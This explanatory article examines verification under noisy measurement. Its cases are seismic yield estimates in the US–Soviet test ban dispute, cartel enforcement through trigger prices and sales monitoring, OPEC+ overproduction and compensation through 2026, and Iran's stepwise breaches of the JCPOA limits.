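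The same explosion would produce a lower magnitude in Nevada. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by Congress's technical advisers, explains why. The rock deep beneath the Nevada site is unusually hot and perhaps partly molten, so it absorbs much of the energy of P waves. The rock beneath the Kazakh site is old, cold and solid, and transmits them strongly. The resulting difference in magnitude is about 0.3 to 0.4 units. If it is 0.35, an analyst who applies the uncorrected Nevada formula to a 150-kiloton Soviet test will get about 416 kilotons, or 2.8 times the true yield.

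The United States had seen this happen with one of its own tests. In 1965 it set off an 80-kiloton explosion called Longshot on an Alaskan island, where the rock also transmits P waves well, and the Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons.

Surface waves offer another way to estimate the difference, since they travel through the crust and mostly avoid the hot rock below. When seismologists compared explosions that produced equally strong surface waves, those in North America had weaker P waves than those in Europe and Asia.

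### What a factor of two means

American officials described their estimates as accurate to "a factor of two", meaning that 95% of the readings of a 150-kiloton test should fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. The errors in magnitude are roughly normal, so the errors in yield are lognormal (the logarithm of the reading follows a bell curve). A reading can be written as Y × e^(σε), where Y is the true yield, ε is a standard normal draw and σ is ln 2/1.96, or about 0.35. Half of the readings should fall between 118 and 190 kilotons, much closer to the truth than the outer limits.

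A test at exactly 150 kilotons has a 2.5% chance of reading above 300. In 20 such tests, the chance of at least one reading above 300 is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. A monitor that treated one such reading as proof of cheating would therefore have a good chance of accusing a country that had always complied. But an alarm threshold of 300 would also miss most individual tests at 200 kilotons:

| True yield | One test reads above 300 kt | At least one of ten reads above 300 kt |
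|---|---|---|
| 150 kt | 2.5% | 22% |
| 200 kt | 13% | 74% |
| 250 kt | 30% | 97% |
| 300 kt | 50% | 99.9% |

If the readings were accurate to a factor of 1.3, the monitor could lower the threshold to 195 kilotons without more false alarms, and the reading from a single 200-kiloton test would exceed it more than half the time.

Robert Barker, who led the American negotiators, told the Senate in 1987 that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might, "with 95 percent probability", have a yield as high as 300 or as low as 75. The Office of Technology Assessment objected that this made a very unlikely error sound almost certain. A 300-kiloton test has only about a 1 in 40 chance of being measured at 150 kilotons or less, and the chance of this happening three times in a row is about 1 in 64,000.

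That last figure assumes that the errors are independent, but by the office's own account, most of the uncertainty came from the site correction. An error in that correction is a bias, which more tests would not expose. The office replied that a cheater could exploit such an error only if it made Soviet tests look smaller and the Soviets knew this. If the Soviets were complying, they would have learned from American complaints that the error was making their tests look larger.

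Combining different kinds of waves reduces random error. If n methods each have an uncertainty factor K and their errors are independent, the combined factor is K^(1/√n), so three methods with a factor of 2 give about 1.5. In Nevada, P waves alone had a factor of 1.45, and a weighted combination of three methods reduced it to 1.33. To remove the bias, the Americans needed to calibrate the Soviet site by recording explosions of known yield there.

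### The accusation

Soon after the limit took effect, the US Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviets denied exceeding the limit. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that it needed a site correction, but chose one about half as large as the data indicated, to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. That July, Under Secretary of State Philip Habib conceded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearings *Threshold Test Ban and Peaceful Nuclear Explosion Treaties* (1977) that the United States could not be certain about tests near the limit, but said the weight of the evidence was that the Soviets had respected it.

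The Reagan administration disagreed. Its March 1987 report to Congress found that a number of Soviet tests were "a likely violation of legal obligations". The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had already made the case for this view in *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984). It argued that the Carter White House had ordered the change in method in 1977 to make violations disappear, and that the new method cut the estimates in half. Within a year, Soviet tests again appeared to be nearly twice the limit, and the estimated yields of 15 tests since 1978 were substantially above it.

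The foundation's best argument holds whatever the size of the correction, because two explosions at the same site share the same bias and analysts can compare them accurately without knowing either yield. The largest tests after 1978 were about twice as powerful as those of 1976 to 1978. Either the later tests were around 300 kilotons, or the Soviets had spent more than two years testing at less than half of what the treaty allowed. The foundation found the second possibility not credible, especially as the Soviets were introducing missiles with much larger warheads.

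The seismic record supports the increase, but the increase has other possible explanations. The Office of Technology Assessment notes a similar pattern at the Kazakh site in the two years before the treaty, and mentions speculation that the Soviets had moved their larger tests there from the Arctic. The Soviets may also have had little need for large tests at first. Both countries were free to test at any yield until March 1976, and the director of Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, testified that the United States had used this time to collect the data for its next generation of warheads. He assumed the Soviets had done the same.

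The claim that the correction was invented as an excuse is weaker. Longshot had shown the need for a correction 11 years before the limit took effect, and government panels of seismologists repeatedly recommended increasing the correction over the following decade. In *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, Evernden and Marsh (1987) also blamed incorrect charges of cheating on the failure to account properly for differences between the two sites. Carter's officials may have welcomed the lower estimates, but the correction needed depends on how well the rock transmits P waves.

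### Judging the whole series

A single reading can provide no evidence either way about whether a test exceeded the limit. With a factor-of-two error, a 150-kiloton test and a 300-kiloton test are equally likely to produce a reading of 212 kilotons, so someone who thought a violation improbable has no reason to change their mind. Livermore's *Decision framework for evaluating compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* therefore calls for decision-makers to consider the probability of a violation and the consequences of a wrong response, as well as the uncertainty of the reading.

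A series of readings gives more information than a single one. If a country often tests at the limit, about half of those tests should read above it. The Office of Technology Assessment found that, with a correction below 0.35, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best estimates above 150 kilotons. The same method put about as many American tests above the limit. All the Soviet estimates were within the 90% range expected from tests at or below 150 kilotons.

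The office also published yield estimates by the seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues for the six largest explosions at the Kazakh site from 1976 to 1986. The table shows their P-wave estimates, which use a correction of 0.35, and the yields that the same magnitudes would imply with half that correction or none. The recalculated yields use the slope of 0.79 from the published relation.

| Date of test | Correction of 0.35 | Half the correction | No correction |
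|---|---|---|---|
| 23 June 1979 | 152 kt | 253 kt | 422 kt |
| 14 September 1980 | 150 kt | 250 kt | 416 kt |
| 27 December 1981 | 176 kt | 293 kt | 488 kt |
| 4 July 1982 | 158 kt | 263 kt | 438 kt |
| 14 July 1984 | 140 kt | 233 kt | 388 kt |
| 27 October 1984 | 140 kt | 233 kt | 388 kt |

With the full correction, the six explosions average 153 kilotons. With half the correction, they appear to be between 233 and 293 kilotons, close to the Heritage Foundation's "nearly twice" the limit. The panel's cautious choice in 1977 was therefore enough to make a compliant country look like a persistent violator.

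The readings are also surprisingly close together. The office calculated that if the Soviets had conducted 20 tests at 150 kilotons and the random error had been a factor of two, there would have been a 92% chance of at least one reading of 225 kilotons or more. The highest reading here is 176. Unless very few tests were near the limit, the random error must have been much smaller than officials said, and most of the "factor of two" was uncertainty about the bias.

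Livermore's statisticians also studied the distribution and concluded that the Soviets were observing some yield limit consistent with 150 kilotons. It is easier to establish that there was a limit than to determine its level. A country that never exceeded 250 kilotons would produce a similar pattern at higher magnitudes, so the distribution is evidence of Soviet compliance only if the correction is about right. Sykes and colleagues chose their correction of 0.35 to make the P waves agree with the surface waves, so that agreement does not independently confirm it.

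Better evidence came in 1989, when a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests. A station in Norway had recorded Lg waves, which travel through the crust, from four of these tests. According to van der Vink and Paine, the wave measurements agreed with the published yields to within a factor of 1.3. Neither man was neutral, since van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that supported a test ban. The check also depends on the Soviets having published honest figures. An official Russian list from 1997 cannot show whether a few tests slightly exceeded the limit, because it gives yields for only some of the underground tests, according to the *General Summary of the Soviet Underground Nuclear Test (UNT) program*.

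The Reagan administration did not accept the statistical argument. In June 1988 its arms control director, William Burns, told Congress that the aim was to verify beyond reasonable doubt that the Soviets were complying. He said the United States called violations likely because it could not yet do that. By that standard, a country could be judged a likely violator simply because its rival had poor instruments.

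### One or two breaches a year

The treaty's negotiators had expected some accidental breaches, because weapon designers cannot predict exactly how powerful a new device will be. A test planned for just under 150 kilotons might exceed the limit. The Soviets suggested an understanding about such mistakes in the spring of 1974, and the two sides discussed it that autumn and again in 1976. *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, reproduces the understanding they reached. One or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, but they would be a cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations.

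This allowance, known as the "whoops" clause, covers explosions that really were too large. Errors in measuring them are a separate problem. The understanding did not define "slight" or specify what reading would justify an accusation. The Office of Technology Assessment recognised that a country could deliberately go a little over once or twice and call it an accident. Two such tests a year would have added up to 28 over the 14 years before ratification. The United States tried to prevent such abuse by telling the Soviets that it would review every breach to check whether it was part of a general attempt to exceed the limit. American petrol-pump inspectors use a similar safeguard when they look for errors that mostly favour the owner.

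About ten slightly high readings in more than a decade would fit within the allowance even if every one were a real breach. The Heritage Foundation cited 15 tests in about six years, which would exceed the allowance because they were too frequent and, at nearly twice the limit, too large.

### Measuring at the test site

To reduce the bias, the original treaty required each country, after ratification, to give the other the yields of two past or future tests from each geologically distinct testing area. But the Senate would not approve the treaty while senators doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests, so the data did not arrive until June 1988. The Heritage Foundation pointed out that the Soviets could have supplied false yields, and the treaty gave the Americans no independent way to check them.

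President Reagan wanted to measure the explosions on site with a system called CORRTEX. Technicians drill a hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes and short-circuits the cable as it expands, and equipment on the surface records how quickly the cable gets shorter. A larger explosion produces a faster shock wave, so the speed indicates the yield. The administration said CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons. It then treated 1.3 as the necessary standard, although in 1974 the government had considered a factor of two adequate.

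For a test near 150 kilotons, misjudging the distance between the bomb and the CORRTEX cable by one metre changes the yield estimate by about 50 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that seismic methods could be just as accurate once the site had been calibrated, which a few CORRTEX measurements could do. Some officials may also have preferred CORRTEX because it cannot detect secret tests and so would be of no use in policing a complete ban. Frank Gaffney, who had recently left the Pentagon, wrote in 1988 that opponents of a complete ban saw these limitations as advantages, because discussing the system used up time.

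The Soviets had earlier rejected on-site measurement, but in December 1987 they agreed to allow it for one or two explosions. The following year, each country measured a test at the other's site. At the Nevada test, CORRTEX reportedly gave between 155 and 163 kilotons, above the limit, while Soviet seismologists estimated 140. The State Department said the test complied with the treaty. This was reasonable, because with an error factor of 1.3, a 150-kiloton test could measure as high as 195, but the Soviets had wanted the same allowance for error in their own tests.

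In February 1990 the Bush administration dropped the phrase "likely violation" and said only that past evidence had suggested some tests exceeded the limit. New verification rules in June provided for CORRTEX-style measurement of tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons and on-site inspection of those above 35, along with seismic monitoring. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September, and it entered into force on 11 December 1990. The Soviet Union had conducted its last nuclear test seven weeks earlier, so the Americans never used the new rules on a Soviet explosion.

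## Cartel quotas: enforcing output limits from a noisy market price

A cartel is a group of producers who agree to restrict output to keep the price up. Its members may have to police one another using only the market price, which depends on how much they all sell and how much buyers want. A low price can therefore mean that a member is exceeding its quota or that demand is weak. American seismologists knew whose bomb they were measuring, but cartel members can't tell from the price alone which of them is cheating.

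Suppose four producers with no costs sell into a market where the price in dollars is 100 minus their total output. Together they earn the most by selling 50 units at $50, so each has a quota of 12.5 units and makes $625 a month. A member who sells slightly more gains $37.50 per extra unit, which is $50 from the sale minus $12.50 because its other 12.5 units now sell for a dollar less. The other three lose $37.50 between them. If all four give in to this temptation, output rises until nobody gains by selling more, at which point each sells 20 units at $20 and makes $400 a month.

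If demand varies, the price will too, in this case with a standard deviation of $6 around its expected level. A member who sells 3 units over quota, nearly a quarter more than its allowance, then lowers the price by only half a standard deviation. Clarke's *Collusion and the incentives for information sharing* credits the economist George Stigler with pointing out in 1964 that apparent cheating on a cartel may just be an outlying observation.

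### The trigger price

Green and Porter (1982), in *Noncooperative Collusion Under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled a cartel that polices itself under these conditions. The journal *Econometrica* published the work in 1984. The members follow a simple rule:

1. In normal months, each member produces its quota, q.
2. At the end of the month, everyone compares the market price with a trigger price that they agreed in advance.
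3. If the price is at or above the trigger, they carry on as before.
4. If it is below, they all produce the competitive amount for T months, whatever they think caused the low price. Then they go back to their quotas.

In the example, g = q(100 − 4q) − 400 is what a member earns in a normal month over and above its profit in a price war. Let δ be the value today of a dollar next month, and α the chance that the price falls below the trigger when everyone complies. The value of being in a working cartel, compared with competing forever, is then

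V = g + δ(1 − α)V + αδ^(T+1)V,

because the cartel either continues next month or resumes after T months of price war. Solving for V gives

V = g/(1 − δ + αδ(1 − δ^T)).

Falling below the trigger costs each member L = δ(1 − δ^T)V. If the trigger is z standard deviations below the expected price, an extra unit of output raises the chance of a price war by φ(z)/σ. The quota holds when the marginal gain from extra output equals the added risk of punishment times its cost:

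100 − 5q = Lφ(z)/σ.

This is the condition for deterring slight shading from a single reading, with 100 − 5q as the gain per unit. The difference is that no court or police force sets L. The penalty is the loss of future cartel profits, so a cartel that earns little can threaten little. (Green and Porter multiply the price by a random factor, while this example adds normal noise to keep the algebra short.)

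### Price wars without cheating

Let δ be 0.99 and set the trigger so that α is 5%. The table shows the lowest quota that the members will keep for different lengths of price war:

| Length of price war | Lowest quota that holds | Profit in a normal month | Share of months in a price war | Average monthly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 18.1 | $498 | 29% | $470 |
| 10 months | 16.3 | $567 | 33% | $511 |
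| 14 months | 14.2 | $613 | 41% | $525 |
| 21 months | 12.5 | $625 | 51% | $510 |

Nobody cheats in any row of this table. The cartel still falls into a price war after 20 normal months on average, because weak demand alone pushes the price below the trigger 5% of the time. The members can work out that nobody cheated, since the rule makes cheating unprofitable. They would all be better off forgiving the low price, but if they expected forgiveness, they would start to overproduce. It is unclear whether real firms could resist renegotiating at that point, which is a weakness of the model.

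The best quota in the table is also looser than the 12.5 that maximises joint profit. Joint profit barely changes near 12.5, so raising the quota slightly costs the members little. A higher quota also makes cheating less tempting, which allows shorter price wars. With a lower trigger and longer wars this cartel could earn more than $525, but its best quota would still be above 12.5. Clarke describes Stigler's work and Green and Porter's as reaching the same general conclusion, that cartels restrict output less when they have trouble detecting cheats.

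With 14-month price wars and the same 5% chance of a false trigger, the lowest quota the cartel can enforce rises steadily with the price noise, σ. Once σ reaches about $9.75, the cartel can't enforce any quota below the competitive level of 20 units.

In a 2009 laboratory experiment, *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, Masaki Aoyagi and Guillaume Fréchette tested how people play this kind of game. Participants repeatedly chose whether to cooperate, seeing only a shared, noisy signal of both players' choices. Their earnings fell as the signal became noisier, as the theory predicts. They earned less than the theoretical maximum when noise was low but more than the maximum when it was high, so some people apparently kept cooperating when self-interest could no longer explain it. Their choices best fitted a strategy of comparing the latest signal with a single threshold, much like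 a trigger price.

### The railway cartel of the 1880s

The best-studied real example is the Joint Executive Committee, a group of American railways that carried grain from Chicago to the Atlantic coast. It operated openly because the United States had not yet banned cartels. The committee set an official freight rate and gave each railway a share of the traffic, and a railway could cheat by secretly offering shippers a discount.

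In 1983 Robert Porter used weekly data to test whether the railways had switched between cooperation and price wars. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, reran his analysis and added new data. The cartel appears to have been stable in 203 of the 328 weeks in the sample according to press reports from the time, 246 according to Porter's method, and 251 according to an 1893 Senate report. After adjusting for grain volume, season and changes in the set of railways, rates were about 44% higher in stable weeks than in other weeks using the press reports, and about 52% higher using the Senate report. The difference is 87% using Porter's method, but a large gap is less surprising there because the method uses the rates themselves to decide which weeks were stable.

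Low rates followed by a recovery fit Green and Porter's model, but would also fit a cartel that kept catching real cheats. Ellison (1994) looked for signs of cheating before the price wars, such as one railway carrying an unusually large or small share of the traffic. According to Mariuzzo and Walsh, he found little evidence that these signs set off the wars and better evidence that random shocks to demand did. Mariuzzo and Walsh measured such shocks by comparing the New York grain price with the price the futures market had predicted. They too found that unexpected shocks, rather than odd market shares, preceded the breakdowns.

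The theory fits this case only loosely in places. In the model, a price war follows unexpectedly weak demand, but Mariuzzo and Walsh describe an unexpected jump in the New York price, which meant that the railways had shipped too little grain at too low a rate. Market shares are also a poor test for cheating by all the railways at once, because their shares would hardly move if they all gave similar discounts.

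Some of the rate cuts may not have been punishment. Ships on the Great Lakes carried grain far more cheaply than trains, but ice closed the route every winter. Lobato and Walsh (1994), in *Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886*, found that the number of weeks until the lakes reopened, unexpected demand shocks and the entry of new railways all helped to explain winter rate cuts. The Chicago and Atlantic entered in mid-1883. According to the Senate data, the cartel kept to the recommended rate in 49 weeks of 1883 but in only 26 weeks of 1884 and 24 of 1885. We would also expect this decline if the new competitor had made the cartel harder to hold together.

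### Why faster reactions can destroy a cartel

Yuliy Sannikov and Andrzej Skrzypacz proved in 2007 that letting cartel members respond to prices every day instead of once a year can make collusion impossible. Their result covers two firms that sell identical goods, receive a continuous stream of noisy price information and can adjust output quickly.

A rough calculation shows why. Let b be the gain from shading by one unit for a year, and σ the noise in the yearly average price. Suppose a cartel tests that average once a year, with the 5% false alarm probability and minimum penalty of 9.7bσ from the single-reading test. False alarms then cost a member about 0.49bσ a year.

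If the members react every month, shading for one month brings in only a twelfth as much as shading for a year, and its cumulative effect on the price is also a twelfth as large. But random noise builds up with the square root of time, so the noise in a month is still 29% of the noise in a year, which makes each monthly test much less informative. With the same penalty, the cartel can use a stricter threshold of 2.28 standard deviations, but it now runs twelve tests a year, and the expected cost of false alarms rises to about 1.3bσ. With daily tests it is 5.9bσ, and if the tests are frequent enough, false alarms cost more than collusion earns.

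Waiting for the yearly average doesn't solve the cartel's problem, because members watch the price in the meantime. After eleven months of high prices, a member can see that the average is far above the trigger and overproduce in December at almost no risk. Plutonium inspectors can add up a year of balances without this problem if the operator has to choose a removal plan in advance.

Sannikov and Skrzypacz found that compensation payments do not sustain the cartel either. When goods are identical, the market price falls by the same amount whichever firm overproduces, so the firms cannot tell from the price who should pay.

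### Watching sales instead of prices

Many real cartels have better information than a noisy market price. *Collusion under monitoring of sales* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2007) studies firms that negotiate prices privately with industrial buyers but can see how much each rival sells. Even then, a price war that punishes everyone equally does not work if total demand is fixed.

Two firms compete for ten customers, each equally likely to buy from either firm when their prices are the same. The firms agree to start a price war if either wins eight or more customers. If both keep to the agreed price, this happens by chance 10.94% of the time, split equally between the two. If one firm cuts its price slightly and raises its chance of winning each customer to 51%, it becomes more likely to win eight or more, but its rival becomes less likely to. The total chance of a price war rises only to 11.01%.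 For a very small cut, the two effects almost cancel, so the deviation adds almost no risk of a price war.

Harrington and Skrzypacz show that firms can collude if those that sell more than their quota compensate those that sell less. A firm that undercuts its rival then expects to pay for the customers it wins. An honest firm will sometimes exceed its quota by chance and have to pay, but at other times it will receive money. A false alarm therefore only moves money between members, whereas in Green and Porter's model it costs every member months of profit.

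The lysine cartel, which fixed the price of an animal feed additive in the 1990s, monitored sales in this way. At a meeting in March 1994, Terrance Wilson of the American producer Archer Daniels Midland (ADM) told the other members that if ADM could be sure of selling 67,000 tons that year, he did not care what they charged. The following January, his colleague Mark Whitacre reported sales of 68,334 tons, about 2% over, and called this "almost on target". Members of the citric acid cartel hired an international accounting firm to audit their sales reports, and members of some cartels made the compensating transfers by buying goods from one another. The model assumes the sales figures are accurate, and Harrington and Skrzypacz leave open why firms would report them honestly.

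### OPEC+ and its overproducers

OPEC+, made up of the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries and allies including Russia, also monitors quantities. Each month it averages outside estimates of every member's crude output, taken from what it calls secondary sources. In February 2025, according to the energy newsletter MEES, its members voted unanimously to replace two of these sources, the US government's Energy Information Administration and the consultancy Rystad, with three data firms, Kpler, OilX and ESAI. Averaging doesn't remove errors that the sources share, and the countries under review choose the sources.

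The estimates were still good enough to show who was overproducing. Argus Media's *Opec+ overproducers update compensation plans* (2025) put the total excess at 4.779 million barrels a day (b/d) between January 2024 and July 2025. That figure adds up 19 monthly rates, so it means an average of 252,000 b/d, or about 145 million barrels altogether. OPEC+ asked the overproducers to make up for this by producing below their targets later. Adding up each country's pledged cuts shows how much it had to repay:

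| Country | Pledged cuts, sum of monthly rates | Average over the 19 months | Share of cuts left until 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | 2.63m b/d | 138,000 b/d | 97% |
| Iraq | 1.40m b/d | 74,000 b/d | 54% |
| Russia | 0.31m b/d | 16,000 b/d | 0% |
| United Arab Emirates (UAE) | 0.31m b/d | 16,000 b/d | 84% |
| Oman | 0.07m b/d | 4,000 b/d | 30% |
| Kuwait | 0.06m b/d | 3,000 b/d | 0% |

Saudi Arabia had already repaid its excess, and Algeria had none. The Times of Central Asia's *OPEC* reports that Kazakhstan's target for September 2026 is 1.628 million b/d, and the country's average excess is more than 8% of that. OPEC+ did not need a sensitive test to detect a deviation that large.

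The response was much weaker than the detection. Under these plans, a country that overproduces must cut its output by the same number of barrels months or years later, so it in effect borrows market share without interest. If oil prices rise in the meantime, the country loses more revenue from the cuts than it gained by overproducing, but that gives it a reason to postpone them again. The compliant members receive no payment, unlike in Harrington and Skrzypacz's scheme, and benefit only if the promised cuts happen and raise the price.

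For some time, the promised compensation cuts mostly did not happen. The plans for Iraq, the UAE, Kazakhstan and Oman should have reduced their combined backlog from 4.41 million to about 3.75 million between August and November 2025. Instead, the backlog grew to 4.57 million, to be repaid from December onwards, according to the revised schedule in Rigzone's *OPEC Receives Updated Compensation Plans from 4 Countries*. It then fell to 3.797 million by the end of February 2026, according to TASS's *OPEC+ states to compensate for 3.797 mbd of excess oil production*. That fall was a little over half of the reduction the countries had promised for those three months.

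OPEC+ also kept extending the deadline for compensating for overproduction. Overproducers originally had until the end of 2024. By December 2024, S&P Global was reporting a deadline of June 2026, and in June 2026 OPEC+ moved it to the end of that year (TASS, *OPEC+ to compensate for overproduction until end of 2026*).

Meanwhile, the group was raising everyone's targets. It reversed a 2.2 million b/d cut between April and September 2025 and began reversing a 1.65 million b/d cut in October. This resembles Green and Porter's punishment phase in that all members produced more after some had cheated. But the members agreed on the increases openly, made them in small monthly steps, and kept the option of pausing or reversing them. The higher targets also permit some output that would previously have counted as excess.

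War then made it hard to tell whether members were pumping less to meet their commitments or because they could not export. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the conflict slowed tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, the route out of the Persian Gulf, according to Associated Press' *Major OPEC+ members end meeting without disclosing 2027 production targets* (2026). In March, Iraq pumped about 417,000 b/d below its quota and the UAE cut 178,000 b/d, according to ENGINE's *OPEC+ members update compensation plans* (2026). Together with 619,000 b/d from Kazakhstan, these figures add up to the 1.214 million b/d that TASS gives as that month's compensation. OPEC+ therefore seems to have counted the Gulf producers' shortfall as repayment, although blocked exports may have caused much of it. In November, most Gulf members were still pumping below their targets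 because of the war, according to EconoTimes' *OPEC+ Keeps December Oil Production Requirements at September 2026 Levels* (2026), which cites Reuters. A monitor that looks only at output would record these wartime shortfalls as excellent compliance.

The UAE left OPEC+ in May 2026, although its 2025 plan had included cuts for that month and the next. In May the remaining seven countries still promised monthly reviews of compensation. Their September statement, reprinted in Al Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, Russia, Iraq, Kuwait, Kazakhstan, Algeria, and Oman Reaffirm Commitment* (2026), promised full conformity with the agreement but did not mention compensation.

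By then the two largest overproducers were disputing the basis for the quotas. OPEC+ had commissioned its first review of how much each member can produce, and planned to use the findings to set quotas for 2027. *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026) reports that the review put Iraq's capacity at 4.9 million b/d. Iraq called this too low and has warned that it may leave if its quota, 4.43 million b/d in December, does not rise. Kazakhstan also objected to its figure. On 29 November the group put off using the findings until its next meeting, due in June 2027, and published no quotas for 2027.

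## Iran's step-by-step breaches: small violations that everyone could see

In July 2015 Iran agreed with six countries (Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United States) and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), took effect in January 2016. Three and a half years later, Iran began to exceed the deal's limits openly and in steps. Inspectors measured the early breaches to within a fraction of a per cent, often after Iran had told them what to expect. The other parties still had trouble responding, because each early step seemed too small to justify ending the deal.

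E3/EU+3 and Iran's *Annex I*, the technical part of the agreement, sets the limits. E3/EU+3 is a diplomatic name for the six countries and the EU. The most important limits concern enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and centrifuges raise that share. Weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90%. For 15 years, Iran was to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin. That amount contains 202.8 kg of uranium, of which only about 7.4 kg is uranium-235. The IAEA's significant quantity for highly enriched uranium is 25 kg of uranium-235.

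Another limit covered heavy water, which lets a reactor run on natural uranium and produce plutonium. The annex is less strict here. It estimates Iran's needs at 130 tonnes until Iran has rebuilt its reactor at Arak, and requires Iran to make any excess available for export. A stock of 131 tonnes could therefore be a violation, or it could include excess that Iran had offered for export but not yet sold. Murphy (2016), in *Iran once again exceeds a nuclear deal limit*, called the figure a "soft limit".

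The main text, E3/EU+3 and Iran's *JCPOA*, calls for the IAEA to verify compliance and sets up a Joint Commission of the parties to deal with problems. If the parties could not settle a dispute, one of them could suspend some of its own commitments or start a process that would restore all the earlier UN sanctions. The second option was so drastic that it was hard to use against a 1% breach.

### Two heavy-water overruns

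On 17 February 2016, a month after the deal took effect, inspectors measured 130.9 tonnes of heavy water, 0.7% over the figure in the annex. Iran shipped out 20 tonnes. An American official quoted by Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, said Iran had not tried to hide anything. *IAEA Takes a Light Touch on Iran's Heavy Water* (2016), published by the Washington think tank FDD, was more critical. It pointed to a footnote in the inspectors' report saying that inspectors had yet to verify the quantity shipped.

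The stock was back at 130.0 tonnes on 25 October and reached 130.1 on 8 November, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016). Yukiya Amano, the agency's director general, had raised the matter with Iran's atomic energy chief on 2 November. The excess was less than 0.1%, or two to three days' output at the production plant's nominal capacity of 16 tonnes a year. Iran offered to export 5 tonnes and then another 6, and IAEA inspectors sealed all 11 tonnes for shipment on 12 and 13 November.

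Amano (2016), in *IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano's Introductory Statement to IAEA Board of Governors*, said it was important to avoid exceeding the 130-tonne heavy-water limit in future in order to maintain international confidence. Iran faced no other penalty. This seems reasonable, since a plant that produces continuously and exports in large batches will sometimes exceed its limit. After exporting 11 tonnes, Iran would also need about eight months of production to reach 130 tonnes again, so it gave up far more heavy water than it had gained. But if Iran was testing the limit, it learned that a small excess would bring only a polite complaint.

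### From 1% over the limit to 60% enrichment

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran was within its limits. On 8 May 2019 Iran's president, Hassan Rouhani, announced that Iran would no longer observe the 300 kg cap. He said it would also exceed the enrichment limit in 60 days if the remaining parties did not deliver sanctions relief, according to the Arms Control Association's *With Further Nuclear Moves, Iran Seeks to Leverage Promised Sanctions Relief*.

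| Date | What Iran had or did | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2019 | 205.0 kg of uranium in the stockpile | 202.8 kg |
| 8 July 2019 | Enrichment to about 4.5% | 3.67% |
| 17 November 2019 | 131.5 tonnes of heavy water | 130 tonnes |
| January 2021 | Enrichment to 20% | 3.67% |
| April 2021 | Enrichment to 60% | 3.67% |

The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2019) reported the first excess in the table, 2.2 kg of uranium, or 1.1% over the limit. That amount contained about 80 grams of uranium-235. A week later, Iran told the agency that it was enriching to about 4.5%. Inspectors confirmed the same day that the level was above the 3.67% limit, using monitors that measure enrichment while the plant runs. In November, Iran also reported its own breach of the heavy-water figure, and inspectors measured the stock the next day.

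In the summer of 2019 these breaches were still reversible and made little difference to how soon Iran could produce enough material for a weapon, according to USIP, the United States Institute of Peace. The later steps mattered much more, though the percentages are a poor guide to how much. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work. The work needed to turn F kg of feed into P kg of product and W kg of waste is

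P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f),

where p, w and f are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, waste and feed, and V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x)). The table applies this to 1 kg of 90% enriched uranium, assuming that the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235.

| Starting material | Work still needed to reach 90% | Share of the work already done |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 193 units | 0% |
| Enriched to 3.67% | 69 units | 64% |
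| Enriched to 4.5% | 60 units | 69% |
| Enriched to 20% | 18 units | 90% |
| Enriched to 60% | 4.5 units | 98% |

Uranium at the permitted level had already received nearly two-thirds of the enrichment work needed for a weapon, which is why the deal also capped the stockpile. Going from 4.5% to 20% completed 41 of the remaining 60 units of work. The later step to 60% was a larger rise in percentage points but completed only 14 units, because only 19 were left.

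Iran began enriching uranium to 20% at Fordow, an underground plant where the deal had banned enrichment. By 13 June 2025, it had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. For comparison, the fuel in Iran's nuclear power station at Bushehr is enriched to 4.5%.

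### Who was punishing whom

Iran argued that the United States had broken the deal first. Iran had accepted the limits in exchange for sanctions relief, and the American sanctions took most of that relief away. The JCPOA records Iran's warning that it would treat reimposed sanctions as grounds for suspending its commitments, in whole or in part. SpaceWar reported in July 2019 that Iran was pressing Britain, China, France, Germany and Russia to help it get around the sanctions, especially to sell oil. On this view, the breaches were a proportionate punishment that Iran could increase if the five countries did nothing and reverse if they helped.

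The argument is strongest for the breaches of 2019, which were small, announced in advance and easy to undo. It is weaker for 60% enrichment, which has little obvious civilian use in Iran and brought the country close to being able to make weapons. The steps also put pressure on countries that had not left the deal, because Iran had no similar limits it could suspend against the United States alone.

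The Europeans tried to preserve the deal. They set up a trading channel, INSTEX, to help companies avoid American sanctions, but it completed only one transaction. In January 2020 Britain, France and Germany began the deal's dispute procedure, but they did not start the process of restoring UN sanctions until August 2025. The sanctions returned the following month.

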